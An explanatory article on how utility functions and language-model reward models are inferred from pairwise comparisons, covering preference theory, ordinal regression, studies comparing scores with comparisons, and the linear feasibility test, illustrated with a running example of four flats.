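# Inferring a Utility Function from Comparisons

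## What does it mean to infer a utility function from comparisons?

A utility function assigns a number to each alternative in a set, with higher numbers for the alternatives a person prefers. An alternative is anything she can compare with something else, such as a flat, a holiday, a draft of a letter, or a course of action. Inferring a utility function from comparisons means working out that function when the only evidence is a list of statements that one alternative is better than another, with no ratings of how good each alternative is.

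Several fields face this problem. Economists infer consumers' preferences from what they buy. Decision analysts, who help people and firms choose, ask questions instead. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a procedure in which a modeler designs a pair of products, asks the decision maker which she prefers, and uses the answer to design the next pair. Search engine developers can get comparisons without asking users anything. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier explain in *Preference Learning* that a developer can assume a user prefers the links she clicked to the nearby links she passed over. AI developers have people compare a language model's answers, then fit a utility function, called a reward model, to the results. In *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo (2025) present this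 kind of learning as an alternative to defining the system's goal by hand in advance.

### Four flats

Suppose a person is looking for a flat and has found four. Two numbers describe each flat, one for its space and one for its closeness to her work, and higher is better for both. Numbers like these, which describe an alternative, are called its features.

| Flat | Space | Closeness to work |
|---|---|---|
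| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 6 |

She says she prefers B to A (B ≻ A) and A to C (A ≻ C). She says nothing about D.

A learner (a person or a program) wants a utility function that agrees with her. One simple candidate is a weighted average of the two features:

utility = w × space + (1 − w) × closeness

The weight w lies between 0, where only closeness counts, and 1, where only space counts. The learner knows the features of every flat but not the weight. A weight of 0.8, for instance, is wrong because it gives A 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 and B 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2, when she prefers B. The learner has to find weights that put B above A and A above C, if there are any, and then see where those weights put D.

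### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A person can have preferences she has never told anyone. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes preferences as the answers she would give if she had to fill in an imaginary questionnaire, even if she never sees one. For every pair of alternatives x and y, the questionnaire offers three answers: "I prefer x to y", "I prefer y to x", and "I regard x and y as equally desirable".

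Economists write x ≽ y when a person finds x at least as good as y. The relation ≽ is complete if, for any x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both). It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is called a preference relation. It determines strict preference and indifference. The person strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y but not y ≽ x. She is indifferent between them, written x ∼ y, when x ≽ y and y ≽ x.

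There are six pairs among the four flats, and a preference relation settles all six. The person looking for a flat has settled two. Transitivity supplies a third, since someone who prefers B to A and A to C must prefer B to C. The three pairs that involve D remain open. Perhaps nobody asked her about them or she has not made up her mind, which is different from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that people often don't need complete preferences. Someone who knows she likes one of five objects best can choose it without ranking the other four.

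A utility function u represents a preference relation if the numbers line up with the preferences in every case:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y)

With finitely many alternatives, every complete and transitive preference has a utility function. The converse also holds, as the Columbia lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state, because "greater than or equal to" is itself complete and transitive on numbers. With infinitely many alternatives, some complete and transitive preferences have no utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein note that a person need not derive her preferences from a utility function, as long as somebody could derive them from one.

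The theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but not that it has the form the learner had in mind, such as a weighted average. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises, a person prefers five rooms on floor 12 to four rooms on floor 20, four rooms on floor 5 to two rooms on floor 12, and two rooms on floor 20 to five rooms on floor 5. These preferences are coherent and have a utility function, but no function that adds a number for the rooms to a number for the floor can represent them. So the learner's formula for the flats is an assumption about the person, which her two statements may or may not support.

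### Ordinal and cardinal utility

If a utility function u represents a preference relation, so does any function that changes the numbers but keeps their order. For the three flats the person ranked, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for B, A and C represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. In the first set, the gap between B and A equals the gap between A and C. In the second, it is 98 times as large. The two sets are equally correct because she never said anything about gaps. Utility in which only the order of the numbers has meaning is called ordinal utility.

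In cardinal utility, the relative sizes of differences also have meaning. Temperature is the usual analogy. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 20°C to 25°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit because the conversion only moves the zero and changes the size of a degree.

Economists once took cardinal utility for granted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they largely agreed that people made decisions in pursuit of pleasure, and that the difference in the quantity of pleasure between two options influenced the choice. On this view, a person preferred an option because it gave her more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure these quantities, so social scientists should limit themselves to ordinal comparisons. His objection led economists to treat preference as the basic notion and utility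 as a way of representing it.

### What lotteries add

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived cardinal utility without treating it as a measure of pleasure. Their idea, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey had anticipated in the 1920s, was to ask people to compare lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes. A lottery here is a list of prizes, such as flats, with a probability for each.

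We can offer the person a choice between flat A for certain and a draw that gives her flat B with probability p and flat C otherwise. She takes the draw if p is 1, because she is then certain to get B, and keeps A if p is 0, because the draw would then give her C. At some probability in between, she should be indifferent. If that probability is 0.7, and we set the utility of B at 1 and the utility of C at 0, then the utility of A is 0.7, the average of 1 and 0 weighted by their probabilities. We can therefore place A on the scale between C and B, which we could not do by comparing only flats offered for certain.

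For this to work in general, her preferences over lotteries must meet certain conditions, or axioms. They must be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy two further conditions, which Osborne and Rubinstein state as follows:

- Continuity: for any three prizes that she ranks strictly, there is a lottery between the best and the worst that she finds exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: if she finds a prize at least as good as some lottery, she also finds a larger lottery that contains the prize at least as good as the same larger lottery with the small lottery in the prize's place, and the reverse holds too.

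If her preferences over lotteries on a finite set of prizes meet all these conditions, there are numbers v(z) for the prizes z such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This is the sum of p(z) × v(z) over all the prizes, where p(z) is the probability of prize z. Any other set of numbers that represents her preferences in this way has the form α × v(z) + β, where α is positive, so only the origin (set by β) and the unit (set by α) are arbitrary. For example, if B is 50 and C is 20 instead of 1 and 0, then A is 41, still 70% of the way from C to B. Results of this type are called representation theorems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes this kind of uniqueness as "unique up to positive affine transformation".

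The person in the flats example has compared only sure things, so her two statements are ordinal evidence. Any firm claim about how much better B is than A would have to come from somewhere else, such as the formula the learner chose.

### The learner's task

If the person had ranked all the flats, we could write down a utility function by giving higher numbers to the flats she prefers. But she did not mention flat D, so the learner has to infer its utility from the comparisons she did make. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 for B, A and C fit everything she has said, but they don't give a utility for D. To infer D's utility, the learner has to assume that utility depends on the features in the same way for every flat. B ≻ A is then evidence about w, which also applies to D and to any new flat.

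Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier call this task object ranking. The learner receives a finite set of comparisons between objects, usually with a list of features for each object. It must produce a function that takes any set of objects, including new ones, and returns them in order of preference. Most methods do this by learning a utility function, which assigns each object a number, and sorting the objects by those numbers. The training data doesn't include the correct numbers, so the learner has to infer the function from the comparisons.

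A utility function normally needs to handle new alternatives. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik contrast a theory that assumes a fixed set of candidates with the infinite space of choices in reality. They study functions of the same form as the one for the flats, with any number of features. Each feature gets a positive weight, the weights add up to 1, and utility is the weighted sum of the features.

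*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a person's true utility function is linear in p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen alternatives can be enough for the learner to rank the rest. With two features, the person would compare three alternatives. These comparisons contain more information than the ones about the flats, because each also records a degree of preference. According to the paper, real datasets are likely to need considerably more than p + 1 alternatives, because the learner does not usually know that the true function is linear or which alternatives to ask about.

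### The comparison graph, and answers that go wrong

A comparison graph has a point for each alternative and an arrow for each comparison, running from the preferred alternative to the other one. For the flats, one arrow runs from B to A and another from A to C. The path from B to C represents a preference for B over C that the person never stated. D has no arrows, so its place in the graph could be above B, below C or anywhere between them, and only the features can narrow this down.

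If she had also said that she prefers C to B, the arrows would form a cycle from B to A to C and back to B. No utility function can fit a cycle, because the number for B would have to be higher than itself.

Real people give answers like that more often than one might expect. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire that describes nine holiday packages by city, hotel quality, food quality and price, and asks participants to compare each of the 36 pairs. Only 15% of about 1,300 responses contained no violation of transitivity. The median participant violated it in 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. The questionnaire was long and, by the authors' own account, exhausting, so these figures probably reflect how tired people compare similar options more than how someone chooses a home. But the difficulty of the choice doesn't easily explain one of the results. Two of the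 packages were the same weekend in Paris with the details listed in a different order. Almost everyone said they were indifferent between the two, yet a quarter of participants gave inconsistent answers when they compared each with a third package.

A person's answers may not match her preferences, because she may misjudge, lose concentration or respond to the wording. Some methods ignore this. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* assumes a single true utility function and no error in the person's answers or in the modeler's record of them. *IncVNM* (2026) describes a recommender system that updates its utility function as users choose products, and it allows for errors. Because errors can produce comparisons that no utility function of the permitted kind represents, it lets the function violate some of them, with a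 penalty. Other methods treat each answer as probabilistic, so a person who slightly prefers B to A will sometimes say she prefers A.

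## Why can ordinary regression not be used on comparisons?

Regression fits a function to examples that come with target numbers. If the person looking for a flat had scored the flats she saw, the learner could look for the utility function u with the smallest squared error:

squared error = Σ (yᵢ − u(xᵢ))²

Here xᵢ stands for the features of flat i and yᵢ for the score she gave it. The learner squares the difference between her score and the function's number for each flat, then adds up the squares.

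A comparison supplies no y. When she says she prefers B to A, the learner finds out only that

u(x_B) − u(x_A) > 0

Both numbers on the left are unknown. All the learner has is the sign of the difference between them.

The comparisons used to train reward models also lack numerical scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives an example from a real dataset. Someone asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma", another gives a longer answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa, and the person prefers the longer one. The comparison consists of the question, the two answers and the person's choice. Neither answer has a score that a regression could use as its target.

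### Making up the scores

An obvious repair is to invent scores that respect the person's order and then run the regression anyway. Suppose the learner fits this function to the flats:

utility = a × space + b × closeness + c

The constant c, called the intercept, lets the function match scores on any scale. With three scored flats and three unknowns, the learner can match any three scores exactly. The table shows the results for three sets of scores, all of which rank B first, A second and C third.

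| Invented scores for B, A, C | a | b | Utility of A | Utility of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 4.11 | 3.33 | 9 | 5.89 |
| 10, 2, 1 | 4.89 | 5.67 | 2 | 5.11 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Scores of 10, 9 and 1 for B, A and C put A well above D, while scores of 10, 2 and 1 put D well above A. Evenly spaced scores aren't neutral either, because they lead to the prediction that she likes A and D equally. D comes out above A exactly when the invented gap between B and A is larger than the one between A and C. She has never said anything about either gap, so the learner's guess about A and D comes from numbers it made up.

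In this example, the regression reproduces the order she gave because the function is flexible enough to match every score. Usually there are more alternatives than unknowns, and then regression can get the order wrong. For example, the learner's original formula, w × space + (1 − w) × closeness, has only one unknown. If w must lie between 0 and 1, the squared error for the scores 10, 9 and 1 is smallest at w = 1. The utilities are then 8 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C, which contradicts her stated preference for B over A. A weight of 0.5 would give the right order, with 5.5 for B, 5 for A and 4.5 for C, but its squared error is 48.5, compared with 27 for w = 1.

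The learner could invent differences instead of scores, for example by requiring that the preferred flat beat the other by exactly 1. For the three flats, this amounts to the scores 3, 2 and 1 again. The requirement also penalizes functions that put the preferred flat more than 1 point ahead. A function that puts B five points above A has the order right, but its squared error on that comparison is (5 − 1)² = 16.

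### Three things called ordinal regression

Anyone who looks for a better method will soon come across the term "ordinal regression". Unfortunately, it means different things in different fields.

In statistics, it means predicting which of several ordered categories something belongs to, such as one to five stars, or mild, moderate and severe. The categories have an order, but nobody knows how far apart they are. Peter McCullagh's 1980 paper on the subject is the standard reference. In his model, each object x has a hidden number s(x), and a series of thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < … divides the number line into one interval per category. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, write the model as

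P(z ≤ k | x) = f(ζₖ − s(x))

The left side is the probability that the category z of object x is k or lower. The function f rises from 0 to 1, and the most common choice is the logistic function, f(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Suppose a flat has s(x) = 5, and the thresholds between "poor", "fair" and "good" are 4 and 6. The probability of "poor" is f(4 − 5), or about 0.27. The probability of "fair" or worse is f(6 − 5), or about 0.73. The probability of "fair" alone is therefore about 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and the probability of "good" is about 1 − 0.73 = 0.27.

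Ordinary regression on the numbers 1 to 5 assumes that all the steps are the same size. The learner instead estimates the thresholds together with s, so the data determine how wide each category is.

McCullagh's model needs a category for each flat, which the person has not given. Afsharrad and colleagues adapt it to comparisons in which people also say how much better one answer is, on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replace s(x) with the difference in utility between the two answers, so the thresholds separate "slightly better" from "better" and so on. Earlier methods set such quantities by hand. Llama 2's developers, for instance, tried requiring differences of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their four grades of preference. Choosing these values by hand has the same weakness as inventing scores for the flats.

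Learning the thresholds seems to help, though not always. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. Their best variant had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve combinations, and hand-set methods scored highest in most of the others. The variant was much better than older methods at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 new comparisons, its prediction was within one level of the human answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best older method, even after the researchers fitted thresholds to that method's output.

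In decision analysis, ordinal regression means inferring value functions from a ranking. The analyst asks a person to rank a few familiar alternatives, then looks for functions, typically one for each feature, whose sum reproduces the ranking. The ranking B, A, C is this kind of data.

Machine learning researchers sometimes use "ordinal regression" to mean predicting ordered categories, as statisticians do, and sometimes to mean learning from pairs. The link between the two comes from *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, by Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer.

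### Counting inverted pairs

Herbrich and colleagues start from objects with ranks, such as documents that a user has marked as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. They replace squared error with a loss defined on pairs of objects. If one object has a higher rank than the other, the loss is 0 when the learned function also puts it higher and 1 otherwise, so a predicted tie counts as a mistake. Pairs with the same rank add nothing to the loss. The total is therefore the number of pairs the function fails to order correctly, regardless of the distance between their ranks.

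Under this loss, w = 0.5 is the better of the two weights for the flats, because it gets both of her comparisons right. The weight w = 1 had the smaller squared error but gets one of them wrong.

Counting inverted pairs also lets the learner use methods for classification, the task of sorting examples into categories. Herbrich and colleagues build a new dataset in which each example is a pair of objects with different ranks, labelled +1 if the first object ranks higher and −1 if the second does. Any function h that ranks single objects can also classify these pairs, by predicting +1 if it ranks the first object higher and −1 if it ranks the second higher. They prove that the average loss of h on the original data equals the fraction of pairs it misclassifies times a factor that is the same for every h, so the function that misclassifies the fewest pairs also has the fewest inversions.

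For a linear utility function, what matters about a pair is the difference between the two lists of features. Flat B has 3 less space than A and 4 more closeness, so the difference is (−3, 4). For A and C, it is (6, −5). Weights a and b agree with the person if they satisfy two conditions:

−3a + 4b > 0 and 6a − 5b > 0

The scores have disappeared, and so has the intercept, since it adds the same amount to both flats in a pair. Herbrich and colleagues derived their pairs from ranks, while the person looking for a flat supplied hers directly, but the method works for both. Herbrich and colleagues then developed a large-margin algorithm, which searches for weights that clearly separate the two members of each pair.

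A classifier for pairs can produce a cycle, which no utility function fits. Herbrich and colleagues point out that this can happen even with the best possible classifier. Restricting the learner to classifiers that compare the utilities of the two items prevents cycles.

To test the method, they generated 1,000 random points with two features each. They computed a hidden utility for every point, added some noise, and divided the results into five ranks with unevenly spaced thresholds. They trained three methods on samples of 5 to 45 points, drawing 100 samples of each size. For each method, they measured how many pairs of the remaining points it put in the wrong order. Their method clearly beat ordinary classification, which treats the five ranks as unrelated labels.

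The comparison with regression is less clear. In the abstract, Herbrich and colleagues list regression among the methods that theirs outperformed, but in the results they describe the two methods' curves as "very close", which they attribute to their choice of settings. Their version of regression ignores any error smaller than a fixed tolerance, which they set at 0.5, and the cut-offs between ranks were at 1.5, 2.5 and so on. A prediction that rounded to the correct rank therefore counted as perfect, which made regression quite similar to fitting intervals. They did not try less convenient settings, and in a second experiment, on real search results, they compared their method only with classification. So the experiment gives little reason to avoid regression when every object has a rank. With comparisons alone, there would have been no ranks for the regression to fit.

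### Why not ask for scores?

Comparisons lack the numbers that regression needs. The learner could instead ask the person to score each flat out of 10, and regression would work as usual.

People use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict rater gives B a 5 and a generous rater gives A a 7, although both would choose B over A. A regression on the pooled scores will put A first. Even one person's scores may drift over an afternoon. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, mention both problems as reasons to prefer comparisons.

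One argument for collecting scores instead of comparisons is that scores should contain at least as much information, because a researcher can turn scores into comparisons by checking which is higher but can't turn comparisons back into scores. Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 people and randomly assigned each person to give numbers or to compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

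| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
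| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People who compared items made fewer errors in every task and finished sooner than people who estimated values. The taglines and search results have no correct answers, so the figures for those tasks measure how often people disagreed with each other. The error rates differed most for distances between cities, where the comparisons derived from people's estimates were wrong nearly half the time.

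People do not seem to compare two things by first scoring each of them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that converting scores into comparisons would lose nothing only if both kinds of answer contained the same kind of random error. A person may have little idea how many kilometres separate two cities and still know that another pair is farther apart.

A comparison still provides less information than a number would if both were free of error. Shah and colleagues also asked which kind of data gives better estimates of the underlying values once a learner combines many answers. They assumed that scores and comparisons both contain normally distributed noise, with standard deviations σ_c for scores and σ_o for comparisons. With n answers about d items, the best achievable squared error per item is dσ_c²/n from scores and proportional to dσ_o²/n from comparisons. The number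 of items and the number of answers affect both errors in the same way, so the choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. The theorem can't be used to calculate the noise levels at which one kind becomes better than the other, because its upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both kinds of question on a few items whose true values are known.

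They then used data from three of the tasks, repeatedly drawing five people from each group and estimating the true values from their answers. Comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer had been about equally noisy, scores had a slightly smaller error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between draws. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks.

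*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found that experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. In the study, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Each expert scored paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, the experts' rankings had an agreement of 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as scores, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

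### When the rater is an AI model

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and these models also seem to be more reliable when they compare answers than when they score them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgments by AI judges of other AI systems' answers. Its main measure was a reliability coefficient, which is close to 1 when differences in the results mostly reflect real differences between the systems. If a judge favours one system's answers, asking more questions will not average that out, so a single judge's reliability has a ceiling. When judges scored answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the ceiling was 0.600 across all nine judges and 0.798 across the six current ones. When judges compared answers in pairs, it was 0.986, although that estimate comes from only 11 systems.

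However, comparing introduced a different error. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also warns that comparisons are more prone than scores to position and length biases, and that comparisons can contradict one another. But it notes that someone who scores one answer at a time may miss a subtle difference between two.

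Comparisons can also record very weak preferences. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes tests of two small OpenAI models as judges. When the models scored pairs of answers out of 10, the average gap was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, and neither model showed a statistically significant difference between the two sets of answers. When asked to choose, the models still picked winners, but they often changed their choice when the researchers repeated the question. A learner given only one of those choices cannot distinguish it from a firm preference.

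Scoring can also require fewer judgments. Comparing every pair among G alternatives takes G(G − 1)/2 judgments, as *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out, and twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders, whereas scoring takes only G. Each of Zhao and colleagues' three categories had 50 paintings, which make 1,225 possible pairs, and the experts compared half of them. As a compromise for AI systems that generate images, *Think Before You Score* proposes a reward model that learns partly from comparisons but then scores each image separately.

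### Scores and comparisons on the same data

None of these experiments shows whether scores or comparisons train a better reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) set out to answer that question in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They noted that earlier datasets contained either scores or comparisons, not both, so nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the method or from the data. They had annotators rate each of two answers to a prompt on a five-point scale, then say which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better).

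The researchers trained two kinds of reward model from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained one with regression on the helpfulness scores and the other with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in utility into a probability of being preferred. They tested how often each reward model scored the better answer higher in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
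|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then strength-weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Regression did slightly better than plain comparisons, but giving more weight to strong preferences closed nearly all of the gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using everything the annotators provided. Their results don't support the idea that comparisons are always better, but they suggest that the two kinds of data complement each other, since combining them worked better than using either alone.

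One reason is that a five-point scale is coarse. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Converting the scores into comparisons would turn all these pairs into ties. Wang and colleagues tried such conversions in early experiments and found them "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry models.

Converting ratings into comparisons can still be useful. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) collected scientists' ratings of research hypotheses and converted them into pairs to train reward models. Both hypotheses in a pair were rated by the same scientist, so a generous scientist's 4 was never compared with a strict scientist's 3. This removes the problem of different scales, but any errors in the original ratings remain.

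The annotators in Wang and colleagues' study scored the answers just before comparing them, which may have made their scores and comparisons agree more. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), some annotators rated answers and others ranked the same answers, and the two groups sometimes disagreed. In one case, those ranking the answers favoured one because it was dense with information and found the other dull. The researchers attribute such disagreements to systematic differences in what people attend to when rating and when ranking. If so, it isn't obvious whether ratings or rankings better reflect what people want.

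### When scores tell the learner more

A ranking of flats does not show whether any of them is worth renting. Someone who prefers B to A and A to C may find B lovely, or may find all three awful. Her comparisons would be the same in both cases, but the learner could tell the cases apart if she scored B 9 or 2 out of 10.

The same limitation affects reward models. In Wang and colleagues' data, a helpfulness score of 4 means "perfectly helpful" and 0 means not helpful. The model they trained by regression typically gave scores within that range, so a developer can use that model to discard all answers that score below, say, 3. Their best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.50 to 2.65 on the benchmark, and these were meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

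A few absolute judgments can supply the missing reference points. Zhao and colleagues took the order of the paintings mainly from comparisons, then used the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to fix the 1-to-5 scale. For language models, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to some of the compared answers. The labels made little difference to accuracy, with changes in the average benchmark score ranging from −0.3 to +0.7 points across four model sizes. Their main benefit is that a high score for an answer is more likely to mean that the answer is good, not just better than the one it was compared with.

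Scores can also show how much a difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe a developer choosing between two language models. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes, but model B answers two other prompts slightly better. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but most developers would want model A.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always get such choices right using only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In their proof, one model is better on the first of two prompts and another model is better on the second. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they would choose different models. Because their comparisons are identical, any algorithm must recommend the same model to both developers, and that model is the wrong choice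 for one of them.

Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. If w is the amount a person would pay to go from answer y to answer y′ for prompt x, the learner chooses the utility function r that minimizes

Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

This is squared-error regression again. It works here because the data include a measured number for each difference, so there is no need to make one up.

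They collected more than 25,000 of these amounts from five people, who reported that each answer took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one experiment, the candidate models differed on only three prompts, so people could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain comparisons. In a larger test with a full-sized chatbot, the two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers gave more weight to pairs for which people would have paid more, training on the amounts scored 56.7%, compared with 52.8% for plain comparisons. Training on the amounts did worse on pairs that differed only in style.

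Nobody paid anything, so the method relies on people's statements about money. It also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much she has already spent. The impossibility result applies only to comparisons between answers to a single prompt. If the developer compared the two models as wholes, that one comparison would settle which to choose, as it did for the people in the experiment with three prompts. But Whitfill and Slocum estimate that comparing two real chatbots this way could take a person weeks.

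## When does any utility function satisfy all the comparisons?

Each comparison requires the utility function to give the preferred alternative the higher number. This requirement is called an ordinal constraint. A utility function is consistent if it satisfies every constraint in the data. Whether one exists depends on the person's answers and on which functions the learner considers.

### If any function will do

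Suppose the learner can assign any number to each alternative. With finitely many alternatives and only strict preferences, a consistent utility function exists exactly when the comparison graph has no cycle.

A cycle of any length rules out every utility function, for the same reason that the cycle from B to A to C and back to B does. If there is no cycle, at least one alternative has no arrow pointing to it, meaning that the person has not preferred anything to it. This is because if every alternative had an incoming arrow, we could start at any alternative and keep going backwards along arrows, each time reaching something she liked better. Since there are only finitely many alternatives, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, and that would be a cycle.

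The learner can therefore build a consistent function as follows:

1. Find an alternative with no incoming arrow and put it next on a list.
2. Delete it from the graph, along with its outgoing arrows.
3. Repeat until the graph is empty. Deleting things cannot create a cycle, so there is always another alternative to pick.
4. Give the last alternative on the list the number 1, the one before it 2, and so on.

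Every arrow now runs from an earlier place on the list to a later one, so the preferred alternative always has the higher number.

Computer scientists call this topological sorting. A program that keeps count of each alternative's incoming arrows handles each alternative and each comparison only once, so its running time is proportional to the number of alternatives plus the number of comparisons. If there is a cycle, the program stops early because every remaining alternative still has an incoming arrow, and the learner must drop or relax a comparison.

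For the four flats, B and D both start with no incoming arrows. Picking B first can lead to the list B, A, C, D and the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1. But D could go anywhere on the list, so there are four consistent orders.

### Ties and infinite sets

*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) extends the test to people who are indifferent between some alternatives. A utility function can satisfy all the comparisons if no cycle of "at least as good as" statements contains a strict preference. This holds for any finite set of alternatives, and for infinite sets whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

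Reasonable people can fail this version of the test. Someone may not care about a difference of one square metre, so she is indifferent between flats of 50 and 51 square metres, and between flats of 51 and 52. If she nevertheless prefers 52 square metres to 50, no utility function can match all three answers. Gorno and Monteiro acknowledge that their result excludes such preferences.

In larger infinite sets, a person's preferences can have no cycles and still fit no utility function. Suppose a flat's space and closeness can each be any number from 0 to 1, and someone always prefers more space, using closeness only to break ties. For each amount of space s, a utility function would have to give the flat (s, 1) a higher number than (s, 0), which leaves an interval between the two numbers. The intervals for different amounts of space cannot overlap, because even the worst flat with more space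 beats the best flat with less. Each interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1, but there are fewer.

This person can rank all the flats, so the difficulty is in finding numbers that match her ranking. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) states Szpilrajn's lemma, that any set of preferences without cycles can be extended to a complete ranking. A learner could never discover the problem from her answers, because every finite list of them is consistent with some utility function.

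### When the function has to be linear

To predict where D ranks, the learner has to go back to utility functions of the features, and restricting the function makes it harder to satisfy all the comparisons.

Suppose someone who likes balance prefers flat E (5 for space, 5 for closeness) to flat A (8, 2) and to flat F (2, 8). Both arrows start at E, so there is no cycle. But no function of the form a × space + b × closeness satisfies both comparisons. E minus A is (−3, 3), so E ≻ A requires b > a. E minus F is (3, −3), so E ≻ F requires a > b.

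No linear function can give E a higher utility than both A and F, because E is exactly halfway between them and so gets the average of their utilities.

Other functions can represent her preferences. For example, the sum of the square roots of the two features is 4.47 for E and 4.24 for both A and F. It is 4.69 for B and 4.06 for C, so it also agrees with the two original comparisons, B ≻ A and A ≻ C.

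### Proving that no weights fit

The vectors (−3, 3) and (3, −3) add up to zero, which is why the two constraints contradict each other. The general test for linear functions looks for sums like this. Let d₁, …, d_M be the difference vectors, each equal to the features of the preferred alternative minus those of the other. For a list of weights w, let w · dᵢ be the sum of each weight times the matching entry of dᵢ, which is the difference in utility. Exactly one of the following is true:

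- There are weights w such that w · dᵢ > 0 for every i.
- There are numbers zᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, such that z₁d₁ + … + z_M d_M = 0.

They can't both be true. If they were, we could multiply each inequality w · dᵢ > 0 by zᵢ and add the results. The total would be positive, but it would also equal w · 0, which is 0.

To see that one of them must be true, consider all the weighted averages of the difference vectors. If one of these averages is zero, the second statement holds. Otherwise, let p be the average closest to zero. Then p works as a list of weights. If p · dᵢ were zero or negative for some i, a small step from p towards dᵢ would give an average closer to zero, which is impossible.

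For the comparisons B ≻ A and A ≻ C, the difference vectors are (−3, 4) and (6, −5). Their weighted averages form the line segment between them, and the point on it closest to zero is (0.5, 0.5). A utility function that weights the two components equally therefore satisfies both comparisons.

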